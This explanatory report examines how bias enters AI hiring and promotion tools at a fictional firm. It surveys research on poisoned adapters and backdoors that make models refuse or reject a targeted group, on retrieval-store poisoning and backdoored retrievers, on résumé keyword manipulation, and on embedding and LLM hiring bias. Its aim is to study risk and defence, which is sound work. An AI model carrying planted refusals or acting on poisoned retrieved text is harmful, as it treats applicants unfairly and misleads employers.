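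An attacker might not need access to a firm's data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes an attacker who trains an adapter on poisoned data and uploads it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A firm that downloads the adapter gets the planted behaviour along with the useful skills.

Several employers might also use federated learning to train a shared model without exchanging personnel files. Each participant trains on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. Al Mamun and colleagues simulated federated learning with ten participants. When one participant poisoned its data, the shared model refused 58.75% of harmless requests about the targeted topics.

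### What the model learns from a few examples

In training, an example changes the weights more if the model did not expect its answer. For a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, one training step changes a word's weight in proportion to

(y − p) × x

y is 1 if the recorded verdict is "ready for promotion" and 0 otherwise, p is the model's predicted probability of that verdict, and x is the number of times the word appears.

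Suppose the model gives a weak review a 5% chance of "ready", but someone has changed the verdict to "ready". The factor y − p is then 0.95, compared with 0.1 for an honest "ready" verdict that the model already expected with 90% probability, so the tampered review pushes the model more than nine times as hard.

Training on a tampered review increases the weight of every word in it. Common words also occur in many honest reviews, which bring their weights back down. If a phrase occurs only in tampered reviews, nothing offsets the increase, and its weight keeps growing until the model predicts "ready" whenever the phrase appears. A large language model is far more complicated, but Wan and colleagues used this simple account to choose their poisoned examples, and the method worked.

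It also helps explain why general performance hardly changes. When the phrase is absent, x is 0 and its weight has no effect. An attack on a group affects more cases, but usually too few to change the average much. If 2% of applicants attended a particular school and the model wrongly rejects an extra 25% of them, its overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

A more general mathematical reason is that once training has minimized a model's error on clean data, a small change in the weights barely raises that error, just as a small step from the lowest point of a valley barely gains height. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that under smooth conditions, a small poison rate ε shifts the weights roughly in proportion to ε and raises the error roughly in proportion to ε². Dividing the poison rate by ten would then divide the added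 error by about a hundred.

In Halder and colleagues' own pre-training experiments, however, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, so the squared rule is only a rough guide to real language models. They also studied general damage to quality, so their result does not measure how large a targeted effect might be.

Ordinary benchmarks can give a poisoned model a higher score than a clean one. Souly and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 easy science questions. The original model got 95% right, a version fine-tuned on clean data got 50%, and a version fine-tuned with 10% poison got 75%. Part of the drop after fine-tuning came from trouble with the multiple-choice format. An employer choosing between the two fine-tuned versions on this score would have picked the one with the backdoor.

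### Teaching a model to refuse one group

Al Mamun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on hiring. Post-training normally teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as being asked how to build a bomb. Their attack trains the model to also refuse harmless requests about a chosen group. The poisoned examples pair these requests with apologies and refusals, but pair matching requests about other groups with normal answers, so the model learns to refuse based on the group.

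The main experiment used adapters for four models, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, up to 12% of them poisoned. The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. The method was then applied to a résumé screener, a medical chatbot and nine other types of application. For the résumé screener, "refusals" in the table includes rejections.

| Setting | Poison rate | Refusals for the target | Refusals for comparison |
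|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, four models | 12% | 88–91% | about 2% |
| General requests, Llama2-7B | 2% | 68% | about 2% |
| One narrow context, Llama2-7B | 0.2% | 73% | about 2% |
| Résumé screening, Llama2-13B | 1% | 27% | 2% |
| Medical chatbot, Llama-7B | 1% | 23% | minimal |
| Nine other applications, Llama2-7B | 1% | up to 40% | under 10% |

Narrowing the target, for example from everything about the Democratic Party to just its healthcare policy, produced slightly more refusals with a tenth as much poisoned data. The poisoned models remained about as helpful on other topics as unpoisoned ones and still refused dangerous requests.

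The résumé screener used Llama2-13B first to summarise a résumé against the job's criteria and then to decide from the summary whether the candidate was a good fit. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned the data for the summaries to target Stanford University graduates. When the model refused to summarise a résumé, the "summary" contained no qualifications, so the candidate did badly in the second step.

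Al Mamun and colleagues ran a paired test of the screener, using 100 résumés of Stanford graduates who suited the job and the same résumés with only the university changed. At a poison rate of 1%, the screener rejected 27% of the Stanford résumés and 2% of the others. They report a demographic parity difference of about 27%, but these rejection rates differ by 25 percentage points. The selection rates are 73% and 98%, a ratio of about 0.74, which is not far above the 0.69 at the fictional firm.

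With only 100 résumés, the 27% has a standard error of about 4 points. The gap is much too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

Stanford graduates are not a disadvantaged group, and targeting them makes the test clean rather than realistic. But a school can be a proxy for a disadvantaged group, and the method does not depend on which school the attacker chooses. If the attacker chose a women's college, the applicants rejected would probably be mostly women.

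The attack is crude, which offers some protection, because a recruiter who opened the summary would see an apology instead of a career history. It is more dangerous in an automated screener that passes on only a score or a yes-or-no decision.

The medical chatbot ChatDoctor asks for a patient's ethnicity before it gives advice. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned adapter on 10,000 real exchanges between doctors and patients. They then asked the chatbot the same 100 medical questions as a South Asian patient and as patients of other ethnicities. When 1% of the adapter's earlier training data was poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of the South Asian patient's questions and hardly any from the other patients.

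### Why refusal is easy to learn

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusing is easier to teach than a new kind of answer, because a post-trained model already knows how to refuse and only has to produce the first few words of an apology. They measure the difficulty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far a new set of probabilities departs from an old one. To raise the probability of refusing from p to α, the smallest possible departure is

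D = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

For example, if a model refuses a certain request 1% of the time and the attacker wants 90%, D is about 3.8. If the attacker instead wants an answer the model gives only 0.01% of the time, D is about 8.0, and higher still if the wording of that answer also has to change. In an experiment with 100 prompts, teaching refusals did need smaller changes to the weights than teaching unfamiliar answers. This may be one reason several published tools for detecting poisoning missed the attack.

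### Whether the poison survives more training

A firm that downloads a model or adapter will usually fine-tune it again on its own data, which might remove the poison's effect. Al Mamun and colleagues tested this by training a poisoned adapter for Llama2-7B on 1,000 clean examples about cricket. After 150 passes through these examples, the model still refused 27% of requests about men, 26% about the Democratic Party, 20% about lawyers and 19% about gamers. In the main experiment, the same type of model had refused about 90% on average. The extra training removed most of the effect, but the remaining refusals would be a serious bias in a hiring tool.

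Souly and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. When they trained on the poisoned examples first, the backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one effect lasted longer. The kind of clean data may matter, since examples about cricket do not contradict a habit of refusing requests about lawyers. In another test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, that made it answer in German after a trigger. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers then cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

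A firm's own records might work in a similar way if they include many normal summaries of the targeted group's résumés. But a firm that does not know which group is the target cannot be sure it has enough of these summaries.

### Count against share

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples when the dataset is ten times larger. In what was then the largest pre-training experiment on poisoning, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random gibberish followed a trigger.

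The number of poisoned documents needed to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger hardly changed with model size. At every size, 250 were enough, but 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so their share differed by a factor of more than 20.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. To make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after the trigger in more than 80% of cases, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. They summarise the results with the formula

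success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset of 100,000 needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

The training settings made a bigger difference. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights, and raising it by a factor of 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

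The backdoor that 250 documents created in pre-training only made models produce gibberish, and only after a trigger that hardly anyone would type by accident. This result doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model biased against women. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

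A general bias can also be expected to depend on the share of records that carry it, because a model that fits its data well gives each type of record the verdict that such records had in the past, as with the skewed verdicts in the previous section. Suppose 30% of group B's records are honestly marked "ready for promotion". An attacker could change 20 of these verdicts to "not ready", or plant 20 "ready" records containing a phrase that appears nowhere else. The table shows the probability of "ready" that the model learns, with a row for honest but skewed managers.

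| What happened to the data | 1,000 records in group B | 100,000 records in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Attacker changes 20 verdicts in group B | 28% | 29.98% |
| Attacker plants 20 records with a unique phrase (probability when the phrase appears) | 100% | 100% |
| Managers overlook a third of those who deserve "ready" | 20% | 20% |

The honest records in group B dilute the 20 changed verdicts, but no honest record contains the unique phrase. If 180 honest records did contain it, and 30% of those had the verdict "ready", the probability of "ready" would be only 37%. The effect depends on the share of poisoned examples among the records that resemble the target, and for a unique trigger that share is always 100%. Real models do not fit their data this perfectly, which is partly why Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 examples rather than a handful.

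This also fits NIST's observation that the amount of poison needed to attack a subpopulation is proportional to the subpopulation's size. The results of Al Mamun and colleagues fall between a unique trigger and a general bias. Al Mamun and colleagues varied the poison rate but not the size of the dataset, so their results don't show whether 1% would still be necessary in a much larger one.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

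Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly weakened a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a follow-up from November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a small image classifier. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each, and labelled them all as 7. The rest of the training data was correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the classifier mistook 9.8% of new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 that had the patch for a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the error rate rose to 60.5%.

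Their explanation is that the poisoned pictures share both a type of digit and a patch. Either could account for the label 7, and training tends to settle on the digit. But the clean pictures show the same digits with different labels, which rules out the digit and leaves only the patch.

Language models behaved similarly. In one test, Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it never appeared when all of them were. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not have the same effect as clean data of the same kind.

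Personnel records may be the kind of clean data that helps an attacker, because they all use the same form and most of them lack the trigger. If a firm tested a suspicious batch of reviews by training a model on that batch alone, it might find nothing wrong, even though the same reviews would create a backdoor in a model trained on them together with the firm's other records.

### How skewed records differ

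To reproduce the managers' skew in the table, an attacker would have to change 100 of 1,000 verdicts, or 10,000 of 100,000. A larger dataset therefore offers some protection against an attacker who targets a big group, but not against skewed records, because the number of unfair verdicts grows with the company.

Solans and colleagues note that honest labelling mistakes can cause the same sort of harm as their attack, and suggest using such attacks to estimate the most harm a few wrong labels could do. This is probably the wrong test for skewed records, because an attacker chooses the few records that do the most damage, whereas managers' errors each do a little damage and are spread over thousands of people.

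An attacker has to use a rare trigger, a narrow target or plausible labels to avoid attention, but skewed records need no concealment. The model also has to change very little to learn from them. By the measure Al Mamun and colleagues use, lowering the probability of "ready" from 30% to 20% is a departure of only about 0.03, compared with 3.8 for the refusals in the earlier example.

More fine-tuning on new company records may weaken a planted behaviour, because most of the new records contain no examples of it. If the original records were skewed, however, more fine-tuning trains the model on the same skew again, because the same managers write the new reviews.

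## How embeddings and retrieved documents bias a recommendation

Retrieval determines which records a model reads before it answers, and bias can enter at this stage in three ways. An embedding model may place equally relevant records differently depending on whose they are, someone may plant documents in the retrieval store, or the system may fetch genuine reviews that managers skewed when they wrote them.

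### From a question to the top k

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describe standard RAG in two steps:

R = the k documents Dᵢ with the highest σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

y = F(q, R, P)

Here q is the question, E is the embedding model, and σ measures similarity. F is the language model, P is its standing instructions, and y is the answer. The second step uses only R, so a document outside the top k doesn't affect the answer, however relevant it is.

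σ is usually the cosine, which for vectors of any length is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a.

Suppose a manager at the fictional firm asks which engineers could lead a team, and the system retrieves the k = 5 closest reviews. The six closest have similarities of 0.847, 0.843, 0.840, 0.838, 0.836 and 0.834. The fifth is the review of an engineer in group B. If her manager had written that she "helped deliver" a project instead of "led" it, the similarity might have been 0.833, a change equivalent to turning the review's vector by about a third of a degree. Her review would then drop to sixth place, and the model would write its answer without it.

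Margins this small are realistic. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that résumés from the right occupation for a job scored only 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from other occupations. When the gap between occupations is that small, a difference of a few thousandths can easily change the ranking of candidates within the same occupation.

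A small k also magnifies the effect of a small average difference between groups. Suppose the firm has one review for each of its 2,000 employees, who fall into two groups of equal size. Similarity scores follow a bell curve in each group, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower than group A's. The table shows how the places in the top k divide between the groups.

| k | Group A's share | Group B's share | Selection ratio |
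|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| 200 | 59% | 41% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 0.56 |

The gap between the averages is the same in every row. The ratio falls because a small k selects only from the far end, where two slightly shifted bell curves differ most in relative terms.

### Names and embedding models

Wilson and Caliskan tested whether embedding models treat groups differently in recruitment. They added a name to the top of each of 554 real résumés, which they paired with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, and the first names suggested a race and a gender. Three embedding models, all derived from Mistral-7B, an open language model, then ranked the résumés by their cosine similarity to each job description.

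The researchers selected the top 10% for each occupation and checked whether one group had significantly more places than another. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison involved 27 tests.

| Comparison | Tests that favoured the first group | Tests that favoured the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White male and Black male names | 100% | 0% |
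| White female and Black female names | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black female and Black male names | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White female and White male names | 25.9% | 18.5% |

Black men did worst by a wide margin. The gender results are harder to interpret, because the models favoured women more often than men within each race but preferred male names overall.

The result for race depended heavily on the choice of names. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used White names that were as frequent as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

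So the models may have responded largely to how familiar a name was. A screening tool that did this would still penalise Black applicants, because Black Americans' names are rarer on average. But an audit can lead to opposite conclusions depending on its list of names.

When the researchers cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. A name makes up more of a short text, so it probably has more effect on the embedding. The fictional firm splits its reviews into passages before it computes embeddings, so an employee's name could affect the embedding of a short passage that contains it more than it would affect the embedding of the full review.

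The percentages in the table show how often a difference was statistically significant, and a significant difference can still be small. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about any particular product on sale today. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly found that changing an irrelevant demographic cue altered what the retriever returned in 28.52% of tests and the final answers of small language models in up to 33%.

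### Yadav's audit of six embedding models

An employer that fine-tunes an embedding model for its own documents might reduce the bias or worsen it. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), a study by a researcher at the staffing company Randstad, compared six models from two families, LaBSE and E5. Four were versions of E5 fine-tuned in one of two ways. Binary fine-tuning trains a model to separate relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones. Knowledge distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model.

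The main test used 99,000 biographies of people in 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav computed the average cosine similarity between men's biographies and women's. A lower average means the model places men and women in the same job further apart, which Yadav counts as more bias.

An early version of the analysis contained a serious statistical error. It treated every pair of a man and a woman as a separate observation, producing up to 290 million observations for a single profession. A difference of only 0.0046 between two models therefore had a p-value of nearly zero, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

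But the pairs are not independent. For example, 17,000 men and 17,000 women make 289 million pairs from only 34,000 people, and one oddly written biography affects 17,000 pairs. Counting each pair as separate evidence can make the uncertainty look dozens of times smaller than it is. Yadav corrected this by giving each model one score for each of the 28 professions and comparing those scores, and by resampling people instead of pairs to estimate the margins of error.

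In the corrected analysis, the original E5-Base model scored 0.776 and the version with binary fine-tuning scored 0.764, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.218). The distilled version scored 0.599. Its p-value was the lowest possible for the test with 28 professions, which means every profession moved in the same direction.

This result did not hold up when Yadav changed the geometry of the vector space. Yadav re-centred the space by subtracting the average embedding from every embedding, and also tried removing the space's dominant directions. The difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and in some cases reversed.

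A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. When all embeddings have length 1, the average similarity between men's and women's biographies equals the dot product (the sum in the cosine formula) of the two groups' average embeddings. Suppose the first number in each embedding represents what all biographies have in common and the second represents gender.

| | Men's average | Women's average | Raw score | Score after re-centring |
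|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.6, −0.1) | 0.35 | −0.01 |

Fine-tuning has weakened the common part and left the difference between men and women unchanged. The raw score still drops from 0.63 to 0.35, which makes the model look much more biased. Yadav's audit does not establish that distillation did this, but a model that spread all biographies further apart would produce the same kind of result.

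A second benchmark, StereoSet, is less sensitive to this problem. It measures whether a model places a sentence closer to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicts the stereotype. For stereotypes about professions, the distilled version of E5-Base had a bias score of 0.0129, compared with 0.0018 for the original. But for race, the original scored 0.0094 and the distilled version scored close to zero. Yadav ran 24 of these tests without correcting for multiple tests, so one or two results could be statistically significant by chance.

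Yadav concludes that distillation increases measured bias, but the evidence seems suggestive at best. It is also unclear why distillation would have this effect here, because E5-Base was the teacher for its own distilled version.

Yadav did not measure any rankings, so an employer cannot use the audit to predict whether a model would leave women off a shortlist. The FairCVdb experiment described earlier is more useful here because it included a count of how many of the best female candidates reached the top 100.

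### Documents written to be found

An applicant can take advantage of embeddings without touching anyone else's records. Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, ranked 100 real computer science résumés against 50 job descriptions. Their attack had three steps:

1. Delete words from the job description one at a time and see which deletions change its embedding most.
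2. Take the 50 most influential words and test which of them bring a particular résumé closest to the job description.
3. Add the best ones to the résumé, as far as they fit the applicant's skills.

On average, the altered résumé rose by 16 places. Phrases worked better than single words, probably because the embedding model took word order into account. Ten three-word phrases raised a résumé by 25 places and ten single words by 12. Adding more phrases did not always help, as 50 two-word phrases raised a résumé slightly less than 20 two-word phrases did.

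Samadi and colleagues distinguish adding phrases to a résumé from poisoning because it leaves the training data unchanged. If the applicant adds only true statements, this is hard to tell apart from following the ordinary advice to tailor a résumé to the job. The advantage would also shrink if every applicant did it. Still, the experiment shows how far a few well-chosen phrases can move a résumé in the ranking without any change in the applicant's abilities.

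*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions, both of which a planted document must meet to change what a language model writes. The *retrieval condition* is that the document's embedding is close enough to the target question's embedding for the document to rank in the top k results. The *generation condition* is that the model would give the attacker's answer if it read only this document.

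The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question will probably reach the top k but contains no answer, while a persuasive document might be too far from the question to reach the top k. Zou and colleagues solved this by joining two pieces of text, one for each condition. At the fictional firm, a fake review might repeat the wording of a question about who should lead the sales team and then falsely praise one candidate.

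In their best-known test, the attacker added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The language model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, although the attacker could neither read the store nor query the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than existing attacks.

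The 97% is probably too high for promotion decisions. It comes from questions with short factual answers, whereas advice on a promotion usually depends on several people's records. The attacker also has to anticipate what a manager will ask. This is easier for an insider, whom Zou and colleagues mention as a possible attacker of private company stores. If the firm uses the same questions in every promotion round, an insider may know them word for word.

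### Attacks on retrieval stores in 2026

Two attacks from 2026 remove some of the limits of the earlier ones. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread a false claim over five documents so that none of them looks suspicious alone. Each document is a paragraph of about 120 words, and in the default setting only 19 to 29 of those words support the claim. One document frames the facts selectively, another treats the claim as background knowledge, and only one states the claim fairly openly.

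The tests covered 108 combinations of datasets, retrieval methods, values of k (the number of documents retrieved), databases and language models. On average, raising k from 2 to 5 increased the attack's success rate by 7.6 percentage points, because more of the planted documents reached the model. Adding a clean second database lowered the rate by 8.4 points. Poisoning that second database too raised it by 11.0 points from this lower level, making the attack slightly more successful than with a single poisoned database.

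Pereira and colleagues also report that the planted documents are hard to detect. However, they measured this with their own scoring scheme, which gives most weight to sentences that state the false claim openly. An attack designed to avoid such sentences will therefore appear hard to detect under this scheme.

In a store of personnel records, an attack like this would look like mild doubts about one person across several reviews. Honest but biased managers might write the same doubts.

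The other attack requires no knowledge of the questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, planted vectors near the centre of the stored embeddings, where there are almost no real documents. A vector at the centre is close to nearly everything. Suppose every text has a similarity of 0.8 with the direction that all texts share. A question and an otherwise unrelated review then have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but a planted vector that points exactly in the shared direction has a similarity of 0.8 with the question. The planted vector therefore outranks every review except those closely related to the manager's question.

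When planted vectors made up about 1% of the store, placing them at a single central position put them in about 30% of top-ten results. Dividing the store into clusters and placing them at the centre of each raised this to roughly 80%.

| Study | What the attacker plants | Must the attacker know the question? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 texts per question | Yes | Attacker's answer to 97% of questions on one dataset |
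| *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 1 text per question | Yes | More effective than existing attacks |
| Pereira and colleagues | 5 mildly misleading texts per question | Yes | Success rises by 7.6 points when k goes from 2 to 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Vectors equal to about 1% of the store | No | Present in roughly 80% of top-ten results |

These results measure different things, so they do not show that attacks have become more powerful each year. For instance, a planted vector in the top ten has met the retrieval condition, but the model might still ignore the text attached to it.

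The attack by Li and colleagues also needs more access than the others. An employee who writes a self-assessment can't choose its embedding, because the firm's software computes that from the text. A database administrator or a supplier that sells documents with precomputed embeddings could insert vectors directly. At the fictional firm, the attack would probably be easy to notice, because the same few reviews would keep appearing in answers to unrelated questions.

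### Backdoors in the retriever

An attacker can tamper with the retriever instead of adding documents designed for an unmodified one. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in the retriever and left the language model unchanged. In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to make a system discriminate.

Their attack begins with the query encoder, the part of the embedding model that handles questions. The attacker trains it towards three goals:

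- A question about the target group that contains the trigger should land close to words that express a stereotype.
- A question about any other group should land close to relevant documents, even with the trigger.
- A question about the target group without the trigger should also land close to relevant documents.

The attacker then publishes the encoder as a useful free component. Once other developers adopt it, the attacker gets biased documents into their stores through ordinary channels, such as web crawlers, data suppliers or internal uploads. The tampered encoder matches those documents to questions that contain the trigger.

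In their main case study, Bagwe and colleagues used a backdoor to plant stereotypes about Jewish people and money. They designed the backdoor to survive fine-tuning and report high success rates in question answering and text generation, but they did not test hiring.

The attacker's main obstacle is that the trigger has to be in the query, which a manager usually types. In the backdoors described earlier, applicants could put the trigger in their own CVs. An attacker could choose a phrase that managers already use, but the bias might then appear often enough for someone to notice. The obstacle is smaller if the system uses a CV as the query, for example to find past employees with similar careers, because the applicant writes the CV.

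There is still little research on attacks that target fairness. The taxonomy by Tran and colleagues describes only two, compared with more than a dozen attacks that make answers wrong or harmful.

### When the retrieved records are genuine

Retrieval can reduce fairness even if nobody has deliberately planted biased data. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with retrieval stores in which between 0% and 100% of the records were unfair. In one task, the models predicted whether American school students had high or low reading scores. The unfair records gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. A store with 20% unfair records was enough to produce biased answers, and larger shares generally increased the bias.

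Fairness also fell when none of the records were unfair. On the reading task, all four models were less fair with clean records than without retrieval. In the other two tasks, question answering and dialogue, most categories of bias got worse to some degree.

This is probably because retrieved text makes a model more likely to give a definite answer. Some test questions did not contain enough information to answer, such as one that asks which of two people is bad with computers and gives only their ages. The right response is "I do not know", but with retrieval the models gave it less often and chose a biased answer more often, although the retrieved records did not support the bias.

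Removing only the best-known biases from the store did not prevent unfair answers either. GPT-4o's answers on several categories involving race became less fair when the store contained unfair records about nationality, even though the records about race were clean.

These are old models, and Hu and colleagues did not test hiring. The Llama models also got fewer than half of the question-answering items right, so some of their apparent fairness was guessing. But the loss of "I do not know" answers is a plausible risk for an HR assistant. A manager who asks for a shortlist expects names, and a few loosely relevant reviews might be enough for the model to supply them even when the records don't settle who belongs on it.

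### The fictional firm's assistant advises on a promotion

The fictional firm's reviews are genuine but skewed against group B. *Fair RAG*, by Haque, Fu and colleagues, describes how retrievers may return skewed context that then biases the language model's decisions. At the firm, the skew can affect both which reviews the assistant fetches and what those reviews contain.

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to find future team leaders among all 2,000 employees, and it fetches 200 reviews. If managers tend to write that members of group A "led" projects and members of group B "supported" them, group B's reviews will be slightly less similar to the question. If the average difference in similarity is 0.2 standard deviations, the assistant fetches about 117 reviews from group A and 83 from group B, as in the earlier table.

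The assistant then recommends everyone in this set whose recorded rating clears the firm's usual cut-off. In group A 10% clear it, and in group B 6.9% do, so the assistant recommends about 12 people from group A and 6 from group B. The selection ratio is 0.49, compared with 0.69 when the assistant considered everyone's rating. This assumes that a review's similarity to the question is unrelated to the rating. In practice, reviews that mention leadership probably have higher ratings, so the two effects would overlap and the ratio would be somewhat less extreme.

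Suppose the manager is choosing between two equally good engineers, one from each group. The assistant fetches n past reviews of each and recommends the one with the higher average rating. Every review of the engineer from group B is 0.2 too low, and each review of either engineer also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/n).

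For comparison, the last column of the table shows a case of poisoning. Someone has replaced one of an engineer's fetched reviews with a fake whose rating is 2 standard deviations lower.

| Reviews fetched for each engineer | Chance that the assistant prefers the engineer from group A | Drop in an engineer's average from one fake review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 81% | 0.2 |
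| 20 | 90% | 0.1 |

With accurate reviews, the chance in the middle column would be 50% in every row. As with extra training data, fetching more reviews averages out the random errors but not the skew, so the assistant gets the wrong answer more reliably. One fake review has the opposite pattern. It does a lot of damage if the assistant reads only a few reviews and much less if it reads 20. (An attacker who plants many documents can still benefit from a larger k, as in the experiments by Pereira and colleagues.)

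Fine-tuning has already taught the assistant to rate group B lower, and it then fetches the same reviews it was fine-tuned on, which appear to confirm that rating. A manager could easily mistake the rating and the reviews for independent evidence, although both come from the judgements of the managers who wrote the reviews. Asking those managers whether they wrote a review could expose a fake, but it would not reveal bias in a real one.

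## What bias a general-purpose model brings before it sees company records

The fictional firm's assistant started as a general-purpose language model, which may already treat groups differently before the firm adds its own reviews. In most recent tests of hiring choices, such models have favoured women and Black candidates. They go through post-training, which can change how they respond to a candidate's gender or race. The common claim that they simply repeat historical discrimination holds up better for age, disability and pay. Amazon's recruiting tool also seems to fit that claim, but Amazon trained it on the résumés of its own past applicants.

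### How a paired test works

In a paired test, researchers give a model two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name. If the model consistently treats them differently, qualifications cannot be the reason. The method comes from field experiments that used fictitious applications to real employers.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, with names and pronouns that signalled one of four racial groups and one of two genders, and had eight models score each version from 1 to 5. They also asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender, to check that the signals worked. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and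 Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

The applicants' original scores could not have shown this. GPT-3.5 gave the top score to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White applicants, but gave them a 4 or higher less often. Either difference could have come from actual differences in qualifications or from chance.

A paired test detects only the effect of the detail that researchers change. If a model ignored names but marked down graduates of women's colleges, a test that changed only names would find no bias.

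### A test of 29 models

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated 100 candidates for each occupation from public labour-market data and wrote each one a résumé. Each résumé had eight versions, with a block of text that stated the candidate's gender, their race (Black or White) and whether they reported a disability. Every model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

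The two candidates also differed in their qualifications, so this was not a strict paired test. Wang and colleagues separated the effects with a regression, which in simplified form is

ln(odds of choosing candidate i over candidate j) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications)

The 20 post-trained models chose women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men (β = 0.119, e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). When a woman and a man with identical qualifications competed directly, the woman won about 53 times out of 100. The models also chose Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

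In the regression, being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, but less than three extra months of work experience. All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability was less consistent, helping candidates in some models and hurting them in others.

The bias also depended on what the résumé contained. Post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but penalized all three groups more when a résumé showed no work experience. Disabled candidates fared worst across both effects.

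### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compared the models with human employers, using a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments from 2005 to 2020.

| Comparison | Post-trained models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women chosen 13% more often | Women got 4% more positive responses |
| Black and White candidates | Black candidates chosen 8% more often | Black candidates got 32% fewer |
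| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | Disabled candidates chosen 6% less often | Disabled candidates got 41% fewer |

On race, the models clearly do not repeat the discrimination that researchers have measured among employers. On disability they do, but much more weakly.

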